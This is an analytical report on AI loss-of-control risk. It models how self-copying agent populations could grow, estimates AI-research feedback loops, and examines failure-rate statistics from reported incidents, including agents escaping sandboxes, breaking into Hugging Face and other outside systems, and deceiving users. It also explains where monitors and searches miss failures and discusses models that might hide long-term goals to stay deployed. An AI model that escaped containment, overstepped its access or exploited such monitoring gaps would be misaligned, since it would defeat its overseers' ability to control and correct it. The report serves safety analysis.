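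The 10% and 20% are illustrative, but there is slightly more evidence for the value of β. OpenAI published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for attacking known software flaws. Fitting the formula to the results for five settings of the model gave values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. Each fit used only three data points, and the task was attacking software, not adding agents to a population. On a web search benchmark, the values were much higher, from 0.113 to 0.328.

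The critical size is very sensitive to these inputs. The rows below that change β or the loss rate follow from the formula above, and Crawley and Tanaka calculated the rest.

| Version of the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| As published | 463 |
| β = 0.025, the lowest fit for software attacks | About 1,780 |
| β = 0.069, the highest fit for software attacks | About 88 |
| Losses a quarter higher, so break-even is 25% | About 2,900 |
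| Agents partly duplicate one another's work | 1,714 |
| A bottleneck limits the group's useful work | 550 |
| Large groups get in their own way | Growth only between 761 and 2,610 |

With the bottleneck, no population can grow if β is below about 0.026, and the lowest fitted value is below that. The data are therefore compatible with a critical size under 100 and also with no critical size. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face outnumber 463, but that doesn't show they had passed a threshold.

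The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the existing population, so a group of 1,000 gains ten times as many as a group of 100. That could be true of a flaw that gives access to a large cloud provider, but not of a stolen account with a spending limit, which supports the same number of new agents however large the group that finds it. If every success added a fixed number of units, losses would eventually match gains and the population would level off. The model also assumes that larger populations are no easier to detect, which seems doubtful.

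The equation also tracks the average population, but all the units in a population succeed or fail together, so a typical population can shrink while the average holds steady. Suppose a population loses 10% of its units during each attempt and a success adds 50%. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds, so five attempts typically multiply the population by 0.9⁴ × 1.4, or about 0.92. The average holds steady only because a few populations get lucky and grow. With these numbers, a typical population would need about 1,900 units to grow.

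Crawley and Tanaka say the model does not show whether present populations are near a threshold. They recommend that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled settings, measure how success changes, and repeat this for every new generation of models. That advice is sound even if the formula is wrong, because published results on cyberattack tasks stop at 16 agents.

### Measurements and guesses

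*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between AI agents, reports reproduction numbers that use some measurements but rest largely on assumptions. It multiplies measured success rates of 40% and 84% by an assumed five contacts to get 2.0 and 4.2. Another calculation assumes that 5% of infected agents recover in each cycle, which gives a range of 21 to 32. If 70% recovered instead, the lower figure would be about 0.9. *AgentWorm* also states that any value above 1 "guarantees" an outbreak. That is true of its averaged equations, but in a Poisson branching process with *m* = 1.1, spread from a single infected agent dies out 82% of the time.

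For AI agents that copy themselves, the evidence on each input is uneven:

| Input | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt produces a copy | Measured on easy targets: about 39% for Guan and colleagues' worm, and up to 81%, without refusals, in Air and colleagues' tests |
| Attempts per copy | Unknown outside laboratories, where researchers supplied the targets |
| Share of machines that are vulnerable and suitable | Estimated for Code Red after the outbreak; unknown for AI agents |
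| Time until somebody removes a copy | Not measured, since nobody defended the laboratory machines |
| Gain from cooperation | Fitted to benchmark results for up to 16 agents on other tasks |

Success per attempt is the best-measured input, but *m* also depends on the others. If a model succeeds in 81% of attempts but each copy finds only one suitable target before defenders remove it, *m* is below 1.

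### Why failed escapes are poor evidence about the next model

When *m* is near 1, a modest change in capability or detection can turn certain extinction into probable growth, and the change from one model to the next can be large. Suppose copies of one model have *m* = 0.3. Each escape produces 1.4 copies on average, including the original, and they soon die out. The success rate in the tests by Air and colleagues rose fivefold in the three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If a new model also raised *m* fivefold, to about 1.5, a single escape would have a 58% chance of starting a lasting population, which no one could have predicted from the earlier failures.

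Even when the model stays the same, a series of failed escapes can wrongly suggest that a population of copies cannot grow. At *m* = 1.1, five independent escapes all die out 38% of the time. The lines that die out contain about 11 copies on average, compared with 10 at *m* = 0.9, so the size of failed outbreaks barely distinguishes a population that could grow from one that must die out. A longer record of escapes would distinguish them, but only if the model, the defenses and the supply of machines stayed the same while it accumulated.

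## How people extend the use of a system they may not control

A deployment can also grow because people keep agreeing to it, without any agent copying itself or breaking a rule. Suppose a company lets an agent read its accounts, finds it reliable, and allows it to draft payments, then to send small ones, then large ones. After a few years the agent runs most of the finance department, and nobody there remembers how to do the work without it. Each approval may have been sensible at the time, even though nobody ever decided to hand over most of the department. This is how passive loss of control would happen. People would still have the right to stop the system, but they would no longer use it or would depend on the system too much to do so.

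### Why one approval leads to the next

Companies use the revenue from a useful AI system to expand it. They buy chips to run more copies of the model and train a better one, which attracts more customers. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the leading companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Users also tend to give agents more permissions over time, because an agent that must ask before every step saves them little time. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires, and warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

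Companies that spend less time checking their models also release new ones faster. Suppose two companies each take eight weeks to build a model, and then one spends four weeks checking it while the other spends one. In three years the first completes 13 generations and the second 17, even if their engineers are equally good. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

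AI companies also use their models to help build and check the next ones. A flaw in the present model can therefore affect both the training of its successor and the tests that should reveal the flaw. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts. Companies set their own thresholds for when automated AI research and development becomes dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

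Meanwhile, the people who should do the checking run short of time. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 automated researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would write about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people working full time could read about 10⁸ words a day, or roughly one part in 10,000. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, that share would fall to about one part in a million after four years. The assumed writing speed may be too high, but even at a tenth of it, people could read only about one part in 1,000.

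Reviewers don't need to read every run to find a behavior that occurs in 1% of them, because a random sample of a few thousand will almost certainly include it. But the sample will probably miss a single run in which something new and serious happens, so people have to rely on other AI systems to choose what they read. Lermen adds that people who keep finding nothing wrong stop checking carefully. They may also lose the skill, just as clinicians who used AI to find tumors became worse at finding them without it.

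### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose a share *g* of every gain returns as a further gain. A first gain of 1 then brings *g*, which brings *g*², and so on, for a total of

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.5 the total is twice the first gain, and at *g* = 0.9 it is ten times the first gain. If *g* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, just as a population of copies can grow without limit when *m* is above 1.

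When several loops start from the same gain, their returns add up. If better models return 0.6 of each gain through research and 0.5 through revenue, the research loop alone would level off at 2.5 times the first gain, and the revenue loop alone at 2 times. Together they make *g* = 1.1, so an assessor who studied each loop separately would wrongly conclude that growth must stop.

For the research loop, 80,000 Hours gives a simple test: *g* is at least 1 if doubling the research effort that goes into AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles their quality. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. If each stage is measured as doublings of output per doubling of input, *g* is the product of the three. Experiments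 also need computing power, so doubling labor may not double effort. If labor and computing power matter equally, doubling labor raises effort by only half a doubling, and the other two stages must multiply to at least 2 for *g* to reach 1.

### How large the research feedback is

The most direct evidence comes from METR's 11-week study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

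METR did not calculate *g*, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 40% of current progress (0.8 out of 2). If that share is the steady return on earlier gains, *g* is 0.4.

| Estimated speed-up | Share of progress due to AI (*g*) | Total from a first gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7% | 1.1 |
| 1.4 times | 23% | 1.3 |
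| 2 times | 40% | 1.7 |
| 2.9 times | 52% | 2.1 |

All four values are well below 1, but they are probably too low if progress is still accelerating, because the latest gains have not yet had time to produce any returns. The value of *g* may also rise as AI takes over more of the work, or fall as easy discoveries run out.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers may need to work about ten times faster to double overall progress, because computing power limits them and new ideas become harder to find. That suggests strong damping, but also that AI already multiplies research labor far more than most people had assumed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Davidson now considers all three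 stages of the loop stronger than before, but thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck and that the outcome "could still go either way".

The cause of the speed-up is in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Agents were then too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's later speed-up could be the same change happening later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributes acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models. METR had access to internal evidence that might settle the matter, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

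OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times faster.

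This sevenfold change does not measure *g*, because the loss shows how fast models improved but not why. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that the change could have happened without feedback if OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used computing power it had in reserve. This is plausible because the starting pace was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It also mentions that a change in how OpenAI's models split up text may have introduced an error.

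Loss also fails to capture much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but, largely because of reinforcement learning, scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two capability indices show no break like the one in the loss data, and METR's explanation for the difference is only a hypothesis.

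Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Those advances would be much better evidence of a high *g*, provided OpenAI showed how much of the work AI had done. Current public evidence suggests the research feedback is substantial and probably below 1, but it cannot rule out a value of 1 or more.

### Lermen's argument from automated research

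Even if *g* stays below 1, progress could outrun people's ability to check it. Lermen's argument has four premises:

1. Automated researchers will produce more than people can review, so oversight will depend on AI monitors and summaries.
2. Better AI will speed up AI research, leaving less time to study each generation before the next arrives.
3. Automation will help capability research more than alignment research, because a score on a coding test is easier to measure than honesty.
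4. A misaligned system far more capable than people could hide its intentions, resist correction and prevent its own replacement.

Developers who discovered the problem late might then be unable to go back to an earlier model, retrain the system or pause.

The third premise has good support. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, the best public score rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. There is no comparable score for whether a model deceives people. The second premise rests on a mathematical model in which the rate of progress is proportional to current capability, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, which gives exponential growth. Lermen concedes that slow experiments, scarce data or scarce chips could prevent this. The estimates Lermen cites also imply that better chips and algorithms together already double effective computing power every 3.7 months, so exponential growth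 would not be new.

The fourth premise matters most to the conclusion but has the least evidence, because nobody can test it on a system that does not exist yet. Without it, the first three premises describe a dangerous loss of oversight that people could still recover from.

### Apollo's "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that AI research speeds up. They expect AI systems to become more capable, and economic and strategic pressure to lead people to use them for more important work with wider permissions. They conclude that society will then probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something sets it off.

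Misalignment or a malfunction could trigger a loss of control. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone will eliminate both, since even a perfectly aligned system can malfunction. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They recommend holding the vulnerable state in "perennial suspension" through monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans.

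The argument depends heavily on the word "forever". If the chance of a trigger is a constant 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If the annual chance is 0.01%, the chance over a century is only about 1%. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the probability, so their argument supports preparation but does not show how urgent it is. They also treat malfunctions as though they were as hard to stop as misalignment, but a broken system does not usually resist repair. A malfunction would therefore cause a lasting loss of control mainly where people had become unable to work without the system.

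### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no system malfunctions or disobeys. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push organizations to replace people with it.

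Formal controls such as voting and consumer choice would remain, but people would have less power to back them up. The next premise is that losses of influence in one area spread to others. Whoever controls the AI economy can shape politics and culture, and that makes the economy harder to correct. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

The main question is whether formal rights can protect people who are no longer needed. Retired people keep their pensions and votes, but working relatives and future retirees support those arrangements, and both groups would have less leverage if AI did nearly all the work. People might also protect themselves by owning the AI systems or using them to defend their interests. 80,000 Hours associates gradual disempowerment with slower scenarios in which growth in chips and robots transforms the economy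 over 5 to 20 years, leaving more time to adapt.

This risk hardly appears in an estimate for any single deployment. An accounting firm that replaces ten clerks with agents adds almost nothing to the risk, but a million such decisions could produce the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Selection for whatever gets a model used

People also decide which models to keep and which to abandon. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argue that this selection affects which motivations models have. Training strengthens the patterns inside a model that lead to highly rated behavior, and developers then choose which models to deploy. Models are therefore likely to have motivations that make them behave in ways that get those motivations selected.

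Models with very different motivations would pass this filter. A model might want high ratings for their own sake, or have a mixture of narrower drives that happen to earn them. It might also have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well because this keeps it in use. People who choose models by their behavior cannot tell these apart as long as they behave alike, and each new user who chooses one adds to its influence.

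Anthropic provided a small example when it chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one that had practiced accepting failure. But developers can also select against bad behavior. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its greater persistence came with unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Such a decision only removes faults that testers can see, so it helps less when the tests miss more.

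### Whether people can take the use back

One objection to all four arguments is that people can withdraw what they have authorized. Companies can cancel permissions, return to an older model or stop training, and some companies did so in 2026.

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because an agent in training had gained limited access to the internet five days earlier. The halt lasted until October 1. OpenAI reports that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more safeguards. This was its second halt in three months, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to need more.

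OpenAI paused and chose to retrain, which are the moves that Lermen fears will become unavailable. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

The halt was also an easy test of dependence, because it covered only work inside OpenAI and customers could keep using ChatGPT. A harder test may have occurred in June, when, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Even this would not show what happens when a whole industry has to stop using AI, because customers could still use weaker or rival models.

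At the end of November, before any emergency, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026) estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's model to estimate how long superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be delayed.

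| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

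The six-week delay has so little effect because it happens only once and other research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. A waiting period for each new AI model has a larger effect because it slows the feedback loop every time, but the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

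The pauses show that companies could still stop their own research in 2026 and were sometimes willing to. They are much weaker evidence that companies could or would stop for long enough to solve a hard problem. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that such a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

People can directly measure how reversible a particular deployment is. A hospital could switch off its scheduling agent for a day, with staff ready to intervene, and record which work stops and how long staff need to take it over. If more work stops each year, or staff need longer to take it over, the hospital is losing control of the system even if the agent never makes a mistake.

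## What the counted incidents say about failure rates

The obvious way to estimate how often agents fail is to divide the number of known failures by the number of runs. Anthropic published the numbers for this after its models broke into outside systems. They give a failure rate anywhere from one in 23,500 to one in 120 million, depending on which ones are used.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and in a day found the first three incidents, which involved six runs. Staff found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. According to Anthropic, an initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web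 addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

| What goes in the denominator | Number | One incident in | One failing run in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity runs in the first search | 141,006 | 47,002 | 23,501 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 2.3 million | 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 120 million | 69 million |

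The models did the same things in all three rows. The incident rate is about 2,600 times lower in the last row than in the first because the wider search added a huge number of transcripts. Of these, 98% showed no sign of internet access, so they added almost no exposure. The units also differ slightly, since a run that starts helper agents can leave several transcripts.

BTW Media argues that the 141,006 runs reviewed should not be used as the basis for a failure rate, because they differ in model, configuration and date. A rate pooled across models can differ greatly from the actual rate of every one of them. If a company makes 100,000 runs with a model that fails once in a million runs and 1,000 runs with a model that fails once in 200, it should expect about five failures, or one in 20,000 runs. That rate is 50 times too high for the first model and 100 times too low for the second.

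### Rare exposure can hide frequent failure

For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, the more useful number is the chance that it fails once a way out is open. As before, that chance is one of two factors in the overall rate:

P(failure) = P(exposed) × P(failure if exposed)

To separate the two, we would need to know how many runs had an open internet connection, which Anthropic has not published. It says only that the model "could have obtained internet access" in the 141,006 runs. It also says that most of its cybersecurity tests are not connected to the internet, but the 141,006 runs may not include those tests.

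Irregular, the company that built the faulty exercises, has not published the number either. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations". At that rate, Anthropic's seven failing runs alone would imply more than 70,000 simulations, but Irregular does not say how many had an open connection.

The six failing runs in the first search are therefore compatible with very different models. The numbers of exposed runs below are hypothetical, apart from the upper limit in the first row.

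| Exposed runs | P(exposed) | P(failure if exposed) |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 100% | 0.004% |
| 1,410 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.014% | 30% |

The figures in each row multiply to one failure in 23,500 runs. When Anthropic simulated the incidents in a setting designed to draw out bad behavior, its newer models did something severely harmful in about 30% of runs, so the last row may be less extreme than it looks.

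The same model can have very different failure rates in different deployments, depending on what share of its runs are exposed. If a model fails in 10% of exposed runs, a customer who seals off the agents but accidentally leaves a connection open in one run out of 10,000 would see one failure in 100,000 runs. If another customer's agents all faced the same kind of impossible task with an open connection, one run in ten would fail.

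One published test comes close to measuring the conditional rate directly. In the UK AI Security Institute's security challenge, all 122 runs were exposed, and agents overstepped in 10 of them, or 8%. That is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. Exposure explains only part of the gap, because the institute counted milder acts and some of its prompts were faulty. Still, 8% is the better starting point for a deployment that needs the internet.

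Exposure also depends on a run's length. Irregular reports that the incidents usually came late, after hundreds of turns, and Anthropic's seven failing runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of work. A ten-minute run adds one to the denominator but has little opportunity to go wrong. If the risk were a constant 0.1% per hour, a one-hour run would fail 0.1% of the time and a 30-hour run about 3%. A company that gives its agents longer tasks can therefore raise the failure rate per run without changing the model. Failures per thousand hours would be a fairer measure, but neither company has published the total hours.

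### How little three incidents can establish

Even with the right denominator, three incidents are very few. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the number that turns up in a search follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* incidents is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / *k*!

The usual 95% interval consists of the values of λ that would not make the observed count surprising. For three incidents, the lower end is the λ at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.6. The upper end is the λ at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is about 8.8. Dividing both ends by 141,006 runs gives a rate between one in 228,000 and one in 16,000. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the count, not for a wrong denominator or incidents that the search missed.

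The six runs were not independent, so counting them instead would make the interval too narrow. For six independent events it runs from 2.2 to 13.1, a sixfold range instead of a fourteenfold one. Four of the six runs were Claude Opus 4.7's attacks on the company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Once Irregular had chosen that name, every further run of the exercise presented the model with the same wrong target. The four attacks are good evidence that the model tends to attack in that situation, but they don't show how common the situation is.

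Clustering makes the count more uncertain. If runs fail independently, the variance of the count is roughly the count itself, here 6, so the standard deviation is about 2.4 runs. If failures come in clusters, the variance is roughly the sum of the squared cluster sizes, here 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, so the standard deviation is about 4.2 runs. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face together form one cluster, which gives a standard deviation of 700, as large as the count itself, so the count amounts to a single event.

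It is also doubtful that the three incidents were independent of one another. All of them happened in Irregular's misconfigured environments. Irregular says that the exercise that inadvertently used a real company's name affected several of its customers, and CyberScoop reports that the companies named Mythos 5, Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in their disclosures. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's system with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Adding up all the AI companies' disclosures would therefore count one supplier's mistake several times.

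The right count depends on which part of the product one wants to estimate. Each exercise provides separate evidence about how models behave once a connection is open. But there may have been only one event in which a supplier left a connection open without noticing, and the 95% interval for one event runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Because that range is 220-fold, the incidents provide almost no information about how often such mistakes happen.

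### What a record of zero failures shows

A company whose agents have never failed badly can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p* the left side is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about 3.0 and the limit is

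*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million clean runs, and the failure must have been possible in every one of them.

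*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the sessions of the company's own coding agents after they end. The system gives suspicious cases a severity level and passes them to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

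| If the number of runs was | Moderate alerts | Upper limit for the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 50 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 17 million |

Neither column gives an exact failure rate. Many of the moderate alerts came from employees who deliberately provoked the agents to test them, so spontaneous cases were rarer than the table suggests. The highest level is for serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so an attack like theirs might not have reached that level, and a count of zero there may not rule out break-ins.

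The monitoring also left out less than 0.1% of the coding work, mainly in custom or local setups. Out of 10 million runs, 0.1% would be 10,000. If one in 1,000 of those went badly wrong, there would be ten unmonitored serious failures, more than three times the upper limit that the rule of three gives for all the monitored runs together. Safeguards are also probably weakest in unusual setups.

The monitoring had a much larger gap outside coding. OpenAI states that "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident", meaning the July tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report adds that this kind of monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research work. The March record of tens of millions of runs with no severe failures was therefore no evidence about the July tests, and it would have been wrong to apply it to OpenAI's agents in general.

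A clean record with one model also may not apply to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitored internal trial of a newer model, the one that left its sandbox to publish results meant only for Slack. Earlier models had stopped at such limits, and tests before the internal release had not revealed the difference. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and let some employees use the model again. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but it doesn't give the number of runs, so the rule of three cannot be used to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

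Finally, the rule assumes independent runs, and the incidents of 2026 had shared causes. If severe failures mostly begin with something that affects many runs at once, such as a new model or a faulty setup, ten million runs in the same five months provide far fewer than ten million independent chances to fail. In the extreme case, we would count months instead of runs. Five months without a severe event are consistent with a rate of up to 3/5, or 0.6 events a month, about seven a year. Upper limits of one in 3.3 million runs and seven events a year are both reasonable conclusions from the same record. The second is probably closer to what a company should plan for if it changes its models and setups every few months.

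### Failures that nobody found

All of these figures count failures that somebody found. If a search detects a share *d* of the failures, the corrected rate is

failure rate = failures found / (*d* × exposure)

If a search detects half of all incidents and finds three, the estimated total is six, and the interval of 0.6 to 8.8 becomes 1.2 to 17.5. When it finds none, the estimate stays at zero, but the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*dn*). If OpenAI's monitor caught only a tenth of the most severe cases, ten million runs with no detected case would put the upper limit at about one in 333,000 instead of one in 3.3 million. Any false alarms have to be subtracted from the count before it is divided by *d*.

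*d* is hard to estimate. Anthropic's first search found three of the four incidents now known, which suggests a *d* of 75%, but with only four incidents the 95% interval is 19% to 99%. The wider search found all four again, which is reassuring, though a search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the wider search, so finding them again was easier than finding unknown incidents.

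Searches can miss failures in two ways, and Anthropic's wider search dealt with only one of them. The first search missed the January incident because it left out the whole set of transcripts that contained it, which a wider search fixes. But a reader can also have the right transcript and judge it harmless. Claude read the transcripts in the wider search, and the after-the-fact monitor that would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident was also built on a Claude model. Two searches that rely on similar models may share blind spots, and if they do, their agreement is weak evidence that they found every incident.

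Victims can't be relied on to notice incidents. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face did notice its break-in and announced it on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. But hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for days, and a single agent that reads a few hundred rows of a database is much easier to overlook. Any count that depends on victims' complaints will therefore be too low, and the undercount is probably largest for failures that are hard to notice.

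OpenAI's evidence on *d* is limited too. Its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some they had not. But failures that are hard for the monitor to see are probably also hard for a busy programmer to see, so doing better than employees is weak evidence that the monitor misses few cases. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary use.

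A company can plant failures in its logs to measure *d* for the kinds it can imagine. If staff insert 50 staged failures without telling the reviewers, and the search finds 45, *d* is about 90% for failures of that kind. OpenAI's monitor got a perfect score on a test of this sort, in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, but the company notes that the test was easier than real use in several ways. Planted failures also resemble what their designers expect, and before July few people would have thought of planting a message board inside a store of software packages.

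### Counting complaints on X

Anthropic and OpenAI searched their own records, while the Loss of Control Observatory looks for failures that users of AI systems report in public. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) says this evidence from real use is needed because models may do things in staged tests that they never do in real settings.

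The Observatory counted 698 cases from October 2025 to March 2026, an average of 116 a month. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives a count of 306 for July 2026, 94% more than in June, which implies about 158 in June. On the whole, the cases are much milder than "loss of control" suggests. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes them as AI systems escaping their users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully. Merely lying or ignoring an instruction would count as at most a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues.

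The counts rest on what people post on the social network X, as the newsletter AInauten points out, and nobody knows how many runs lie behind them. The number of cases in a month is roughly a product of five things:

cases = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share posted on X × share the Observatory finds

Only the count on the left side is known. Its increase from 158 to 306 is much too large to be chance if the posts are independent, since such counts typically vary by only about 13 to 17 from month to month. Something on the right side rose, but not necessarily the failure rate. If people used agents 20% more in July and were 60% more likely to notice and post a failure, the count would have risen by 92% even if the systems had not changed. This is plausible for July because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all disclosed break-ins in the second half of the month. Such news probably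 leads people to watch their agents more closely and to mention things they would earlier have ignored.

Undercounting is just as likely. Users who don't notice that an agent has deceived them have nothing to post, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about an agent that deleted their data. The six Anthropic runs that came to light in July could not have been counted when they happened, because nobody had noticed them. Selective reporting also weakens the evidence that cases are becoming more severe, since people are more likely to post a dramatic failure than a dull one.

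The Observatory is still useful for the purpose Shaffer Shane and colleagues set out. Hundreds of cases from ordinary use are good evidence that agents ignore instructions and mislead people outside the laboratory, and a new kind of failure may appear on X before any developer tests for it. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of agent runs, which is missing. If developers published how many runs their customers make each month, one could at least check whether complaints are growing faster than use. It would be better to have people check a random sample of runs for failures, with the customers' consent, whether or not anybody had complained.

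## Estimating failures that tests have not yet shown

People can count incidents only after they happen. A company deciding whether to release a model has to estimate its failure rate beforehand, from tests that are often thousands of times smaller than the deployment. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the model receives a million queries a day. The chance of at least one harmful answer in a day is

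1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(1,000,000) ≈ 63%

A test of 1,000 such queries would show nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

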